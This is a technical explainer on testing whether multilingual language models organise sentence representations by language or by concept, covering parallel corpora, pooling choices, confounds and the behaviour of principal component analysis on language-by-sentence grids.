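# Using dimensionality reduction on hidden states to test whether multilingual models organise meaning by language or by concept

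## What it means to organise meaning by language or by concept

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages with one set of trained parameters. It represents each sentence as a series of long lists of numbers. Researchers compare these lists to find out which sentences have similar ones, and whether the similarity comes from a shared language or a shared meaning.

If a multilingual model organises meaning by concept, its internal representation of a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis should lie closer to that of the Japanese translation than to that of a Hindi sentence about cooking, which shares the language and script but little else. If it organises meaning by language, the sentence about cooking should be closer. The blogger dnhkng, in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, found the translation closer through the middle layers of four large models. Martins and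 Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied nearly the same question in a much smaller model and concluded that language is the main organising factor throughout. Both findings could be right, since the models differ. But the two studies also measured different quantities under the same name, which alone could produce a disagreement.

### From text to vectors

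A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Martins and Dunn studied, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. At each layer the model combines a token's vector with those of the tokens before it and adds the result to what was already there. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step like this:

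h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here the vector h(i, j) is the hidden state of the token at position i after layer j, and f_j is the computation that layer j performs. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, one hidden state can hold several kinds of information at once, such as the word, its language and information that helps predict the next word.

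To compare sentences, researchers usually average the hidden states of a sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence at each layer. They commonly measure how close two vectors are with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This design doesn't reserve any part of the model for a particular language. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. All of that text went through the same layers, so researchers have to measure whether translations end up near each other.

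The measurement requires parallel sentences, which are translations of the same sentence into several languages. Holmström and colleagues took 1,012 sentences in ten languages from FLORES-200, a public collection of translations. These form a grid of 10,120 cells, with a row for each language and a column for each sentence. Moving along a row changes the content but not the language, and moving down a column does the reverse.

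### The additive picture

A simple equation describes such a grid at one layer:

x(l, c) = m + u(l) + v(c) + r(l, c)

The vector for sentence c in language l can be written as x(l, c) = m + u(l) + v(c) + r(l, c), where m is the mean of all sentence vectors. The language part u(l) is the mean for language l minus m, the content part v(c) is the mean of all translations of sentence c minus m, and r(l, c) is the remainder. Any set of vectors can be split this way if every sentence appears in every language, so the split alone isn't evidence about the model. The substantive assumption is that r is small, which would mean that Hindi, for example, shifts every sentence by nearly the same amount in the same direction, regardless of its content.

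In the opening test, subtracting the Japanese translation from the Hindi sentence about photosynthesis cancels the content part of the equation and leaves the difference between the two language parts, plus remainders. Subtracting the Hindi cooking sentence instead cancels the language part and leaves the difference between the two content parts. The test therefore compares the size of language differences with the size of content differences.

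Whether sentences group by language or by meaning depends on which contributes more to the distances between them, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the overall mean and the remainder are both zero. Hindi contributes +3 to the first coordinate and Japanese −3, while photosynthesis contributes +1 to the second and cooking −1. The Hindi photosynthesis sentence is then at (3, 1), its Japanese translation at (−3, 1), and the Hindi cooking sentence at (3, −1). The photosynthesis sentence is 6 away from its translation but only 2 away from the cooking sentence, so the sentences group by language. If language instead contributes ±1 and content ±3, those distances become 2 and 6, and the sentences group by meaning, although both arrangements hold exactly the same information.

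If a sentence's vector is close to the sum of a language part and a meaning part, the shift from an English sentence's vector to that of its German translation should depend on the pair of languages and not on the sentence. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) contains an early test of this on mBERT, a Google model that turns text into vectors but does not generate text. The test averages the shift over thousands of sentence pairs, adds the average to each English vector and checks whether the nearest German vector is the right translation. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, also split mBERT's vectors into a language-specific and a language-neutral component. The neutral component was enough to match sentences and words across languages with high accuracy, but not to judge the quality of a translation, which depends on finer differences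 in meaning.

More recent evidence for the content part comes from a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took each English sentence and averaged the vectors of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then removed the component along this average from the vectors of the English sentence and an English paraphrase of it. The similarity between sentence and paraphrase fell sharply, above all in the central layers, and it fell less when they removed an unrelated sentence's average instead. Because the average included no English, the translations must have shared something specific to that sentence with the English vectors.

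Dumas and colleagues consider a stricter version, in which the language part and the content part lie at right angles to each other. One could then change the language of a hidden state without changing its content. The additive equation does not guarantee this, because u and v may point partly in the same direction.

### Recoverable, dominant and used

Studies of multilingual models often conflate three claims about language. Language is *recoverable* if researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify it from hidden states. Language is *dominant* if it accounts for most of the variation among the hidden-state vectors. The model *uses* language if its output depends on the part of the hidden state that encodes it.

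In the example with two coordinates, a probe can recover language by checking the sign of the first coordinate, whether language contributes ±3 or ±1. Language is dominant only at ±3. Whether the model uses it depends on the later layers. If they multiply the first coordinate by zero, language has no effect, even when it is recoverable and dominant.

Language can also be recoverable in a real model without being dominant. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Holmström and colleagues found that just two directions account for 98 percent of the variation. Their probes could still identify the language, but largely from the remaining directions.

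A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model uses the property being probed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that the probe and the model are separate systems, so a probe's success shows a correlation but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes read linguistic properties that the model's own task did not require, and proposes instead removing the property from the hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) both restate that a probe's success does not establish use.

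The share of variation a feature accounts for is also a poor guide to how much a model uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about the same input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy answer accounted for over 50 percent of the variation and the hard one for about 5 percent. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clusters for the easy answer and no clear trace of the hard one, so anyone who relied on the plot would have missed that the network computes the hard answer too.

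*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that changing a small part of the vector is enough to control the output language. Overwriting 400 of the 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, depending on the model, made Llama and Aya models write in a chosen language while largely keeping the content. These few coordinates could still account for much of the variation, because the method picks the ones where averages differ most.

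Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case in which a system uses information that no simple probe could find. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every result depends on the numbers, but a linear probe would detect only noise. Language models are unlikely to work this way, since the technique is too slow for most practical purposes, but the example shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is unused.

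*When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to showing a property that dominates the hidden states but that the model does not need. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, sentences form visible language clusters along the two directions of greatest variation. The researchers removed the language directions from the middle layers, restored them in higher layers, and gave the model school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Average accuracy rose from 69.8 to 70.8 percent, so the language directions had some effect on the score, but the model could do the mathematics without them. However, as the researchers removed more of the language directions, the model increasingly answered in English whatever the language of the question. A claim that a model uses language therefore has to specify which behaviour it affects.

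These distinctions matter for Martins and Dunn's conclusion. Language is plainly recoverable in the model they studied. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the mean sentence vector for each language. In the three layers they report in the main text, 98 or 99 percent of sentence vectors lay nearest to the mean of their own language. A probe also distinguished about 200 languages at every layer, with an average F-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.88 and 0.91.

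Counting how many sentences lie nearest to their own language mean does not show whether language is dominant. In the earlier grid, where language contributes ±1 and content ±3, the Hindi photosynthesis sentence at (1, 3) is 3 away from the Hindi mean at (1, 0) and about 3.6 away from the Japanese mean at (−1, 0). Every sentence in the grid lies nearest to its own language mean, although content accounts for nine tenths of the variation. Cosine distance, which Martins and Dunn used, gives the same result. Language may well be dominant in Llama 3.2 1B, but showing this requires comparing translations with other sentences in the same language, as in the opening test. Martins and Dunn also describe the information as "relevant and used by the model", although in none of their four experiments did they alter a hidden state and record the effect on the output.

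### What counts as the same concept

"Concept", like "organise", has no settled meaning. For Dumas and colleagues, a concept is the sense of a single word. They label one concept CAT and list the words for it in each language, such as "cat" in English and "Katze" and "Kater" in German. For Acevedo and colleagues, a concept is the meaning of a whole sentence, which a translation or paraphrase preserves. In dnhkng's test, it is a topic, such as science, law or cooking.

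Two sentences can match in one of these senses and differ in another. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" share their word senses and topic but assert different things. A model could group biology sentences from every language in one region, yet place a sentence no closer to its translation than to another sentence about biology. The test by dnhkng cannot distinguish grouping by topic from matching translations, because it has only one sentence per topic in each language, so any two sentences on the same topic are also translations of each other. With several sentences per topic, the content part v(c) divides further into a part shared by all sentences on the topic and a part specific to each sentence.

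A model can mix languages without grouping sentences by meaning. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) examines models of English and Finnish. In the middle layers, the points for the two languages overlap heavily in a two-dimensional plot. Finnish sentences also become more similar to random English sentences in these layers, so the overlap cannot establish that translations share a representation. A further comparison, with shuffled sentence pairs as a control, did support a shared representation.

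### From translation models to generative models

The question took its present form in research on machine translation. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, studied a Google system that was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate 102 languages to and from English. They ran nearly 3,000 parallel sentences through its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, and averaged the hidden states of each sentence.

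They then scored every pair of languages with SVCCA. This method keeps the directions that hold 99 percent of the variation in each language's sentence vectors, finds the linear combinations in which the two languages' vectors correlate best, and averages those correlations. Finally, they drew a map in which pairs of languages with high scores lie close together.

The map resembled a family tree. The Slavic languages formed a cluster, with the South Slavic languages in a smaller cluster inside it. Turkish was near Azeri, and Uzbek was near Kyrgyz and Kazakh. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even at the input to the encoder, although they shared no tokens because the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman script. Script visibly influenced the map at the input, but higher in the encoder its influence faded and language family mattered more, until Serbian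 and Croatian overlapped.

Each point on the map is a language, not a sentence, so the map cannot show whether a sentence lies near its translation, and the clusters are not evidence that the model groups sentences by language rather than meaning. SVCCA also ignores constant shifts, so the language part u(l) of the additive picture does not affect the score. If the remainder were zero, every pair of languages would score a perfect 1. The family clusters must therefore come from the remainder, most likely because related languages depart from the common pattern in similar ways. Kudugunta and colleagues also caution that languages with a common script may belong to one political bloc, which affects what people write about on the web.

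Work on mBERT around 2020 compared individual sentences and words. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) gives perhaps the plainest illustration of the additive picture, in which a word's vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. The method subtracts the average vector of the word's language, adds the average vector of another language, and looks for a translation among the nearest words. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022), Chang, Tu and Bergen studied XLM-R, a model that learned to fill in missing words in 100 languages. They reported that some directions separate languages, while others encode a token's position or part of speech in much the same way across languages. Shifting hidden states from one language's mean towards another's made the model predict more words of the second language, which is evidence that the model uses these differences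 between languages when it makes predictions.

Generative models such as Llama and Qwen changed the question somewhat. They have to write in a particular language, so language must matter by the last layer, and interest moved to the layers between input and output. Many studies now place language-specific information mainly near the input and the output, with a shared representation in the middle, where translations receive similar vectors. Martins and Dunn dispute this account. Dumas and colleagues observed that earlier evidence for a shared representation rested on similarity, probes and other non-causal observations. They instead moved hidden states from one run of a model into another and recorded which word came out, and in which language.

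## Choosing the sentences and extracting the vectors

To compare the effects of language and meaning, researchers need a language-by-sentence grid, in which every sentence appears exactly once in every language. They run each sentence through the model on its own and keep one sentence vector per layer. Their choices at this stage can create or hide language clusters.

### Why every language needs the same sentences

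A language mean reflects both the language and the average content of its sentences. When every language has translations of the same sentences, the average content is the same and cancels out when two means are compared. If the sentences differ, the difference between the means also reflects their content.

In the earlier example with two coordinates, suppose language contributes ±1 and content ±3. If the data include both sentences in both languages, the Hindi mean is at (1, 0) and the Japanese mean at (−1, 0), a distance of 2. If the Hindi data contain only the photosynthesis sentence and the Japanese data only the cooking sentence, the means move to (1, 3) and (−1, −3), about 6.3 apart. Most of that distance comes from the topic, but a plot coloured by language would show it as a difference between languages.

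*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) uses English, German and Finnish sentences that are not translations of one another. These sentences can be used to track how a model's hidden states for one language change during training, but a gap between the hidden states of two languages could come from differences in the sentences' content. If a sentence lacks a translation in one language, the grid of sentences and languages is unbalanced, and the simplest remedy is to drop that sentence in every language.

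### FLORES-200 and other parallel corpora

The usual source of parallel sentences is FLORES-200. It grew out of a smaller collection that Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They took 3,001 English sentences, averaging 21 words, from 842 articles, with a third each from news, children's non-fiction and a travel guide. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended the collection to 204 languages. Professional translators worked from the English, separate reviewers scored the translations, and a language was included only when its quality score passed 90 percent. Two parts, of 997 and 1,012 sentences, are public.

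In *DEPART*, a study of why models perform unevenly across languages, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) chose FLORES-200 over the alternatives for its coverage, translation quality and number of sentences per language. One alternative, Tatoeba, has up to 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 112 languages, according to *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025). Each pair joins English to one other language, so the Turkish and Japanese sentences need not be translations of each other. Tatoeba therefore suits comparisons with English but does not provide a ready-made grid of the same sentences in every language.

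The quality of FLORES translations varies by language. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker per language to check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+, the current version. The speakers judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. These counts are rough because each language had only one judge. But if a translation differs in meaning from the original, a large distance between their vectors is not evidence that the model separates the languages, so it is worth having a speaker read a sample first.

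### Which languages and how many sentences

Holmström and colleagues chose ten languages that all their model families and test sets covered reasonably well. They caution that three are Romance languages and that all ten are comparatively well represented in training data, so the results may not hold for rarer languages.

The choice between related and distant languages depends on which conclusion needs the harder test. Related languages share many words and often a script, which brings the vectors of translated sentences closer together for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Grouping by language is therefore more convincing when it appears among related languages, as Martins and Dunn found for Spanish, Portuguese and French. Distant languages have less in common on the surface, so closeness between their translations is better evidence of shared meaning. A set of ten languages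 can include both kinds.

With ten languages, 100 sentences are enough to fill a plot with 1,000 points. More sentences make language means and scores more reliable. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of independent sentences, so going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by about two thirds. But FLORES sentences are not fully independent, because Goyal and colleagues typically took three to five consecutive sentences from an article, and the public set of 1,012 comes from only 281 articles. A sample of 100 should include at most one sentence per article.

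### Separating topic from sentence

Separating topic from sentence, which dnhkng's test could not do with one sentence per topic, means splitting the content part of a vector in two:

v(c) = t(k) + s(c)

Here t(k) is what all sentences on topic k share, and s(c) is what is specific to sentence c. With several sentences per topic, researchers can estimate t(k) by averaging the content parts of the topic's sentences, then estimate s(c) by subtracting that average from the content part of sentence c.

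Researchers can measure the distance from a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis to three Japanese sentences: its translation, a sentence about another part of biology, and a sentence about cooking. The language difference is the same each time. If both biology sentences are closer than the cooking sentence, but the translation is no closer than the other biology sentence, the vectors group by topic only. If the translation is clearly the closest, they also distinguish sentences within a topic. Adding paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording, shows how much the distances depend on particular words.

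*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides topic labels for 1,004 of the sentences in FLORES, covering seven topics that range from 83 sentences on geography to 252 on science and technology. Four annotators labelled the English versions, and the translations use the same labels. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a sentence about the heart pumping blood, two annotators chose science and two chose health. Weak grouping by topic may therefore reflect uncertain labels. Sentences on the same topic should come from different articles, because shared names and events could otherwise be mistaken for a shared topic.

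### Base or chat model

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it can process a sentence without added formatting. A chat model is also trained on instructions, and its input normally includes special markers around the user's message and sometimes an English system prompt. These extra tokens are the same for every sentence, so including them in the average makes all sentences look more alike.

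Leaving the tokens before the sentence out of the average isn't quite enough, because they still influence the tokens that follow. Martins and Dunn placed a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before one that could be Spanish or Portuguese. They averaged only the tokens of the ambiguous sentence, but its vector still shifted, most of all after French. An English system prompt could have a similar effect, so the cleanest comparison is to give both kinds of model only the sentence itself.

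Instruction tuning can change the result. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, Holmström and colleagues needed 20 directions to cover 98 percent of the variation at the layer where one of their sharing scores peaked. In the instruction-tuned version they needed two, and tokens of different languages mixed more. The larger models they compared, BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B, changed only modestly.

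### One vector per sentence

Translations rarely have the same number of tokens, and their tokens do not match up one to one, so researchers reduce each sentence to a single vector, a step called pooling.

One option is to take the hidden state of the last token. In a generative model, only this state can reflect the whole sentence, since no token's vector depends on later tokens. But the model also uses it to predict the next token. The last token of a written sentence is usually a full stop, so much of the vector may concern how the next sentence will begin. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens worked better than using the last token for computing vectors that steer a model's handling of a language. It attributes the weakness of the last token to its position and to punctuation. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations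 in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token results can be unstable and differ between generative models.

The usual average over all tokens gives articles, prepositions and punctuation the same weight as nouns and verbs. This probably favours grouping by language, because articles, prepositions and punctuation carry much information about the language and little about the topic. Word order may add to the effect, since much of an English sentence follows the verb, while a Japanese verb usually comes at the end of its clause and cannot be reflected in the hidden states before it.

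Averaging only content words should favour meaning instead. *PoolBench* (2026), which compares 19 pooling methods, defines this one as the mean over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The method requires software that identifies parts of speech in every language, and the software's errors will differ between languages. "Content tokens" can also mean every token in the sentence except padding and special markers, so a study should define the term.

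The first token can also distort any average, because its hidden state can be abnormally large. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector grows to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others. It then keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

Suppose the first vector in a 25-token sentence is 500 times as long as each of the others. It contributes 500/25 = 20 to the length of the average, while the other 24 tokens together contribute at most 24/25 = 0.96. Two such sentences with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.998. In a 50-token sentence the first vector would contribute only 10, so languages that need more tokens could separate from the rest in a projection purely because of their token counts. In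 GPT-2 models the first vector is closer to ten times as long as the others, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), so it distorts the average less.

When a model places a special start marker before the text, it is safer to keep the marker in the input, leave the first position out of the average, and check the lengths of the remaining vectors. Deleting the marker may not remove the large vector. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swaps the marker with the token in 16th position and concludes that the marker and the first position both contribute to the effect. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, and the first piece of the actual sentence carries the large vector instead. In three of Google's Gemma models, however, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds the huge values only when the marker is present. Deleting the marker can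 also harm the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports much worse performance when a model that always had the marker in training is run without it.

### Confounds that a balanced grid leaves in place

Script usually varies with language. In Martins and Dunn's test on about 200 languages, the probe identified Thai almost perfectly, but no other language in the data used the Thai script. Hindi had the lowest score of Llama's officially supported languages because the probe confused it with others in the same script. If clusters follow script more closely than language family, script is probably responsible. When each script belongs to a single language, no analysis can separate the two. Uppadhyay and colleagues had this problem with 12 South Asian languages in ten scripts, nine of which were used by only one language each.

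FLORES-200 offers a partial solution because it includes Kashmiri in both Arabic and Devanagari script, and Minangkabau and Central Kanuri in both Arabic and Latin. A large distance between the two versions of one language would suggest an effect of script. But models may know these languages poorly, so comparing Serbian in Cyrillic with Croatian in Latin script may be more informative.

Shared names and numerals have the opposite effect, making translations look alike. An English sentence and its Turkish translation may both contain the tokens for "Berlin" or "2009". This may explain why *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* found translations more similar than random pairs even in an untrained model. FLORES contains many names. When Taguchi and colleagues used only the names from the English sentences as translations, they scored above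 zero in every language they tried, all of them in Latin script. One sign of this confound is that translations are already close at the input, especially between languages with a common script. Removing sentences with names and numerals tests how much the confound matters.

A sentence and its translation can have similar vectors just because they are similar in length. Long sentences tend to have long translations, and averages over many tokens tend to lie nearer the overall mean. Comparing the translation with an unrelated sentence of equal length controls for this.

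A tokeniser splits words into many more pieces in some languages than in others, so an effect of token count can be mistaken for an effect of language. Uppadhyay and colleagues count tokens per word separated by spaces, which does not work for Japanese and Chinese. In a balanced grid, researchers can compare the token counts of translations directly. If the languages line up along an axis in order of token count, that count may explain the axis. For scores based on single tokens, Holmström and colleagues drew 10,000 tokens from each language so that each had equal weight.

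Translation can make languages look more alike or more different than they would in original writing. Every FLORES sentence outside English is a translation from English, and traces of English phrasing could pull the other languages towards it. Goyal and colleagues expected such effects to be marginal, but they were considering translation systems for rarer languages, which make far worse errors. Taguchi and colleagues note that the Japanese translations are consistently in the polite register, although written sources like these would normally use the neutral one. This politeness becomes part of the Japanese language mean and can set Japanese apart from the other languages. Repeating the analysis on texts first written in languages other than English would help expose both effects.

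In a balanced grid, every language has the same mix of text domains, so domain cannot create language clusters. Travel guides and news reports differ in more than topic, however, so domain can still affect how the content clusters. The choice of domain also limits how far a result generalises, so Martins and Dunn, who had analysed parliamentary speeches, repeated the analysis on translated TED talks and got similar results.

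### A worked example and what to record

Take ten languages and 100 sentences, with 20 sentences from each of five SIB-200 topics. The model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Counting the starting vectors as layer 0 makes 33 stored layers. At 4 bytes a number, the data take up:

10 × 100 = 1,000 sentence vectors per layer

1,000 × 33 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 540,672,000 bytes, or about 0.54 GB

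Storing every token's hidden state instead would take about 16 GB at 30 tokens per sentence, but researchers could then try another pooling method without rerunning the model.

To repeat the extraction, another team needs to know:

- the exact model and version, whether it is a base or chat model, and its numerical precision;
- the corpus version, the sentence identifiers, and each language with its script;
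- the full input, including any start marker, template or system prompt;
- the maximum length in tokens. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, a limit of 128 cut off a German sentence of 177 tokens, and the German vectors had to be extracted again;
- the layer numbering, and whether the last stored layer comes before or after the model's final normalisation;
- which tokens enter the average, and how the code excludes padding, the filler tokens that bring sentences in a batch to equal length;
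- any later rescaling. Martins and Dunn standardised their sentence vectors separately at each layer, which can change which coordinates dominate the distances.

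## Projecting with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each sentence vector from several thousand numbers to two, so that researchers can plot it. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining variation is greatest. These directions, the first two principal components, become the axes of the plot. The groups that appear depend on the model and on how many languages and sentences the researchers chose. Changing those numbers alone can make the sentences group by language instead of by topic.

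### The algorithm

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers and four sentences gave the values in the second column.

| Sentence | Vector | After centring | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, photosynthesis | (14, 22) | (4, 2) | (4.2, 1.4) |
| Hindi, cooking | (12, 24) | (2, 4) | (4.2, −1.4) |
| Japanese, photosynthesis | (8, 16) | (−2, −4) | (−4.2, 1.4) |
| Japanese, cooking | (6, 18) | (−4, −2) | (−4.2, −1.4) |

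PCA first centres the data by subtracting the overall mean, here (10, 20). Without this step the first axis would mostly point from zero towards the mean, and would describe what all the sentences have in common instead of how they differ.

The next step is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates vary together. If X is the table of centred vectors, with one row for each of n sentences, the matrix is S = XᵀX / n. In the example both coordinates have a variance of 10 and their covariance is 8:

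S = [10 8; 8 10]

PCA then finds the directions w that S scales without turning, so that Sw = λw. These are the eigenvectors of S, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. Here the variance is 18 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). The total is 20, so the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the second for 10 percent.

Finally, PCA scales the components to length 1 and projects each centred vector onto them. Each original coordinate depended on both language and content. After projection, the first coordinate depends only on the language and the second only on the content.

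With vectors of 4,096 numbers, S has almost 17 million entries, so software usually avoids computing it by using singular value decomposition, which writes X as the product UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, and squaring the numbers on the diagonal of Σ and dividing by n gives the variances. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) describes an equivalent method for genetic data, which also has few samples and many measurements. That method starts from the much smaller matrix XXᵀ, which contains the dot products between pairs of samples.

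Because the pairwise products are enough to draw the plot, it can't distinguish between two models whose sentence vectors have the same pairwise products, even if the models computed those vectors differently. McVean similarly points out that populations with a history of migration and populations with a history of isolation can have identical projections.

### Fitting each layer or sharing axes

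Fitting PCA separately at every layer gives the plane that captures the most variance at that layer, but the axes have no common meaning across layers. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a plot can flip between neighbouring layers even when the vectors have barely changed. Two components with nearly equal variance can also swap places or rotate into each other.

Researchers can remove most of this by rotating and reflecting each plot to match the previous one as closely as possible. This alignment is harmless because it preserves the distances within each plot. Rescaling the plots to the same size is riskier because it hides whether the groups grew or shrank.

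To compare hidden states across layers, they must be projected onto the same axes. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) projected one input's hidden states at successive depths onto a single plane, for an ordinary run and for one in which the model repeated some of its layers. The two paths separated slightly during the repeated layers and remained slightly apart up to the output.

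Each layer adds to the hidden state, so vectors tend to grow longer with depth. When a language-by-sentence grid is plotted on axes shared across layers, the differences between layers may therefore hide those between languages or content. Centring each layer on its own overall mean and scaling it to the same total variance should help. It can also be useful to fit the axes at one early layer and project the later layers onto them. If languages separate early and again near the output, this shows whether they do so along the same directions, which fitting each layer independently cannot show.

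### What the first two axes show on a balanced grid

The additive picture from the first section leads to a rule for which groups will dominate the plot. Suppose a grid of L languages and C sentences has no remainder, every language part has length a, and every pair of language parts is equally far apart. Suppose the same of the content parts, with length b.

Because the L language parts average to zero, they span only L − 1 directions. Their total variance is a², and by symmetry every direction gets an equal portion of it. The same reasoning applies to content:

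variance of each language direction = a² / (L − 1)

variance of each content direction = b² / (C − 1)

Language and content do not covary on a balanced grid, since every language appears with every sentence. The covariance matrix of the whole grid is therefore the sum of a language matrix and a content matrix. If the language and content parts also lie in orthogonal subspaces, each principal component is purely a language direction or purely a content direction, and PCA sorts them by variance. Language takes the first axis when a²/(L − 1) is larger than b²/(C − 1). In terms of language's share of the total variance, the condition is:

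a² / (a² + b²) > (L − 1) / (L + C − 2)

| Languages | Sentences | Share that language must exceed to take the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1,012 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 997 | 0.1% |
| 204 | 8 | 96.7% |

With 8 languages and 8 sentences, language and content variance are each spread over 7 directions, so the counts give neither an advantage. With 2 languages and 997 sentences, the content variance is spread over 996 directions and the language variance lies along one, so the first axis separates the languages once language accounts for more than about 0.1 percent of the variance. The second axis then shows content, because two languages differ along only one direction. Two separate clouds in such a plot are therefore weak evidence that language is dominant. Overlapping clouds, like those in the Finnish-English plots mentioned earlier, are more informative.

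Comparing distances directly is much less sensitive to the size of the grid. The average squared distance is 2a²L/(L − 1) between translations and 2b²C/(C − 1) between sentences in the same language. The fractions L/(L − 1) and C/(C − 1) stay between 1 and 2, so adding sentences barely changes the comparison.

### When the variation is uneven

Real sentences are not equally far apart. Two sentences about biology have more in common than a sentence about biology and one about football, and a few strong contrasts, such as news against travel guides, can account for much of the content variance. The first axis follows the single direction with the most variance, whether that variance comes from language or content. In the grid with 2 languages and 997 sentences, suppose one direction accounts for 5 percent of the content variance. Language must then account for about 4.8 percent of the total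 variance to determine the first axis, nearly fifty times the share it would need if content were spread evenly.

Language can account for the most variance and still not show in the plot if its variance is spread over more directions. In the earlier grid of ten languages and five topics with 20 sentences each, suppose language accounts for 40 percent of the variance, topic for 30 percent and the specific sentence for 30 percent. The five topics span four directions, with 7.5 percent of the variance each, while the ten languages span nine, with about 4.4 percent each. The topic directions therefore come first, and the plot shows topics.

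The languages are sampled unevenly too. Population geneticists have argued for years about the same problem with populations. In McVean's example of two populations, the larger sample lies closer to the centre of the plot because the projections must average to zero. With 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, the larger sample lies four times closer. Eight European and two East Asian languages would give a similar picture if the first axis separated the two groups. The European languages would look central only because the researchers had chosen more of them.

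*Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* gives an example in which three equally related populations appear unevenly spaced because their sample sizes differ. McVean concluded that drawing equal samples is the only way to avoid this distortion. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* objects that equal samples are not enough if some groups contribute more to the covariance than others, and rejects PCA as a tool for the field. That seems too harsh for hidden states, where researchers know which language and sentence each point represents and can check the plot against the full vectors. But the objection about covariance still applies, because even in a balanced grid, where every language has the same number of sentences, an axis can mainly separate one unusual language from the rest.

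### Why eight groups do not fit in a plane

Projecting onto two dimensions loses most of the variation between eight groups, even when the groups are all equally far apart. Such groups span seven dimensions, each with one seventh of the variation, so any plane within that span keeps exactly 2/7 of it, or about 29 percent.

All seven directions have the same variance, so small irregularities in the data determine which plane PCA selects. One axis might separate the first group from the second, and the other might separate the third from the fourth. The remaining four groups would then overlap at the centre of the plot, although they are as far from each other as the groups at the edges are. Some overlap is therefore normal with eight languages or eight topics, and a plot with eight clearly separate groups implies either very tight groups or uneven distances between them.

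### Ng's experiment with eight languages and eight topics

David Noel Ng, who writes as dnhkng, made the best-known recent plots of this kind for a blog post in March 2026. He used eight sentences, one each on science, poetry, history, cooking, law, medicine, sports and economics. Each appears in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi, which makes 64 sentences in total.

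Ng passed the sentences through four models and extracted a vector for each one at every layer. Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, has 64 layers and uses all its parameters for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token: MiniMax M2.5 has 62 layers, GLM-4.7 has 92, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has 36. The first version of the post introduces the result as "new empirical evidence" that language and thought are separate in these models, but a later version acknowledges earlier work and covers five models.

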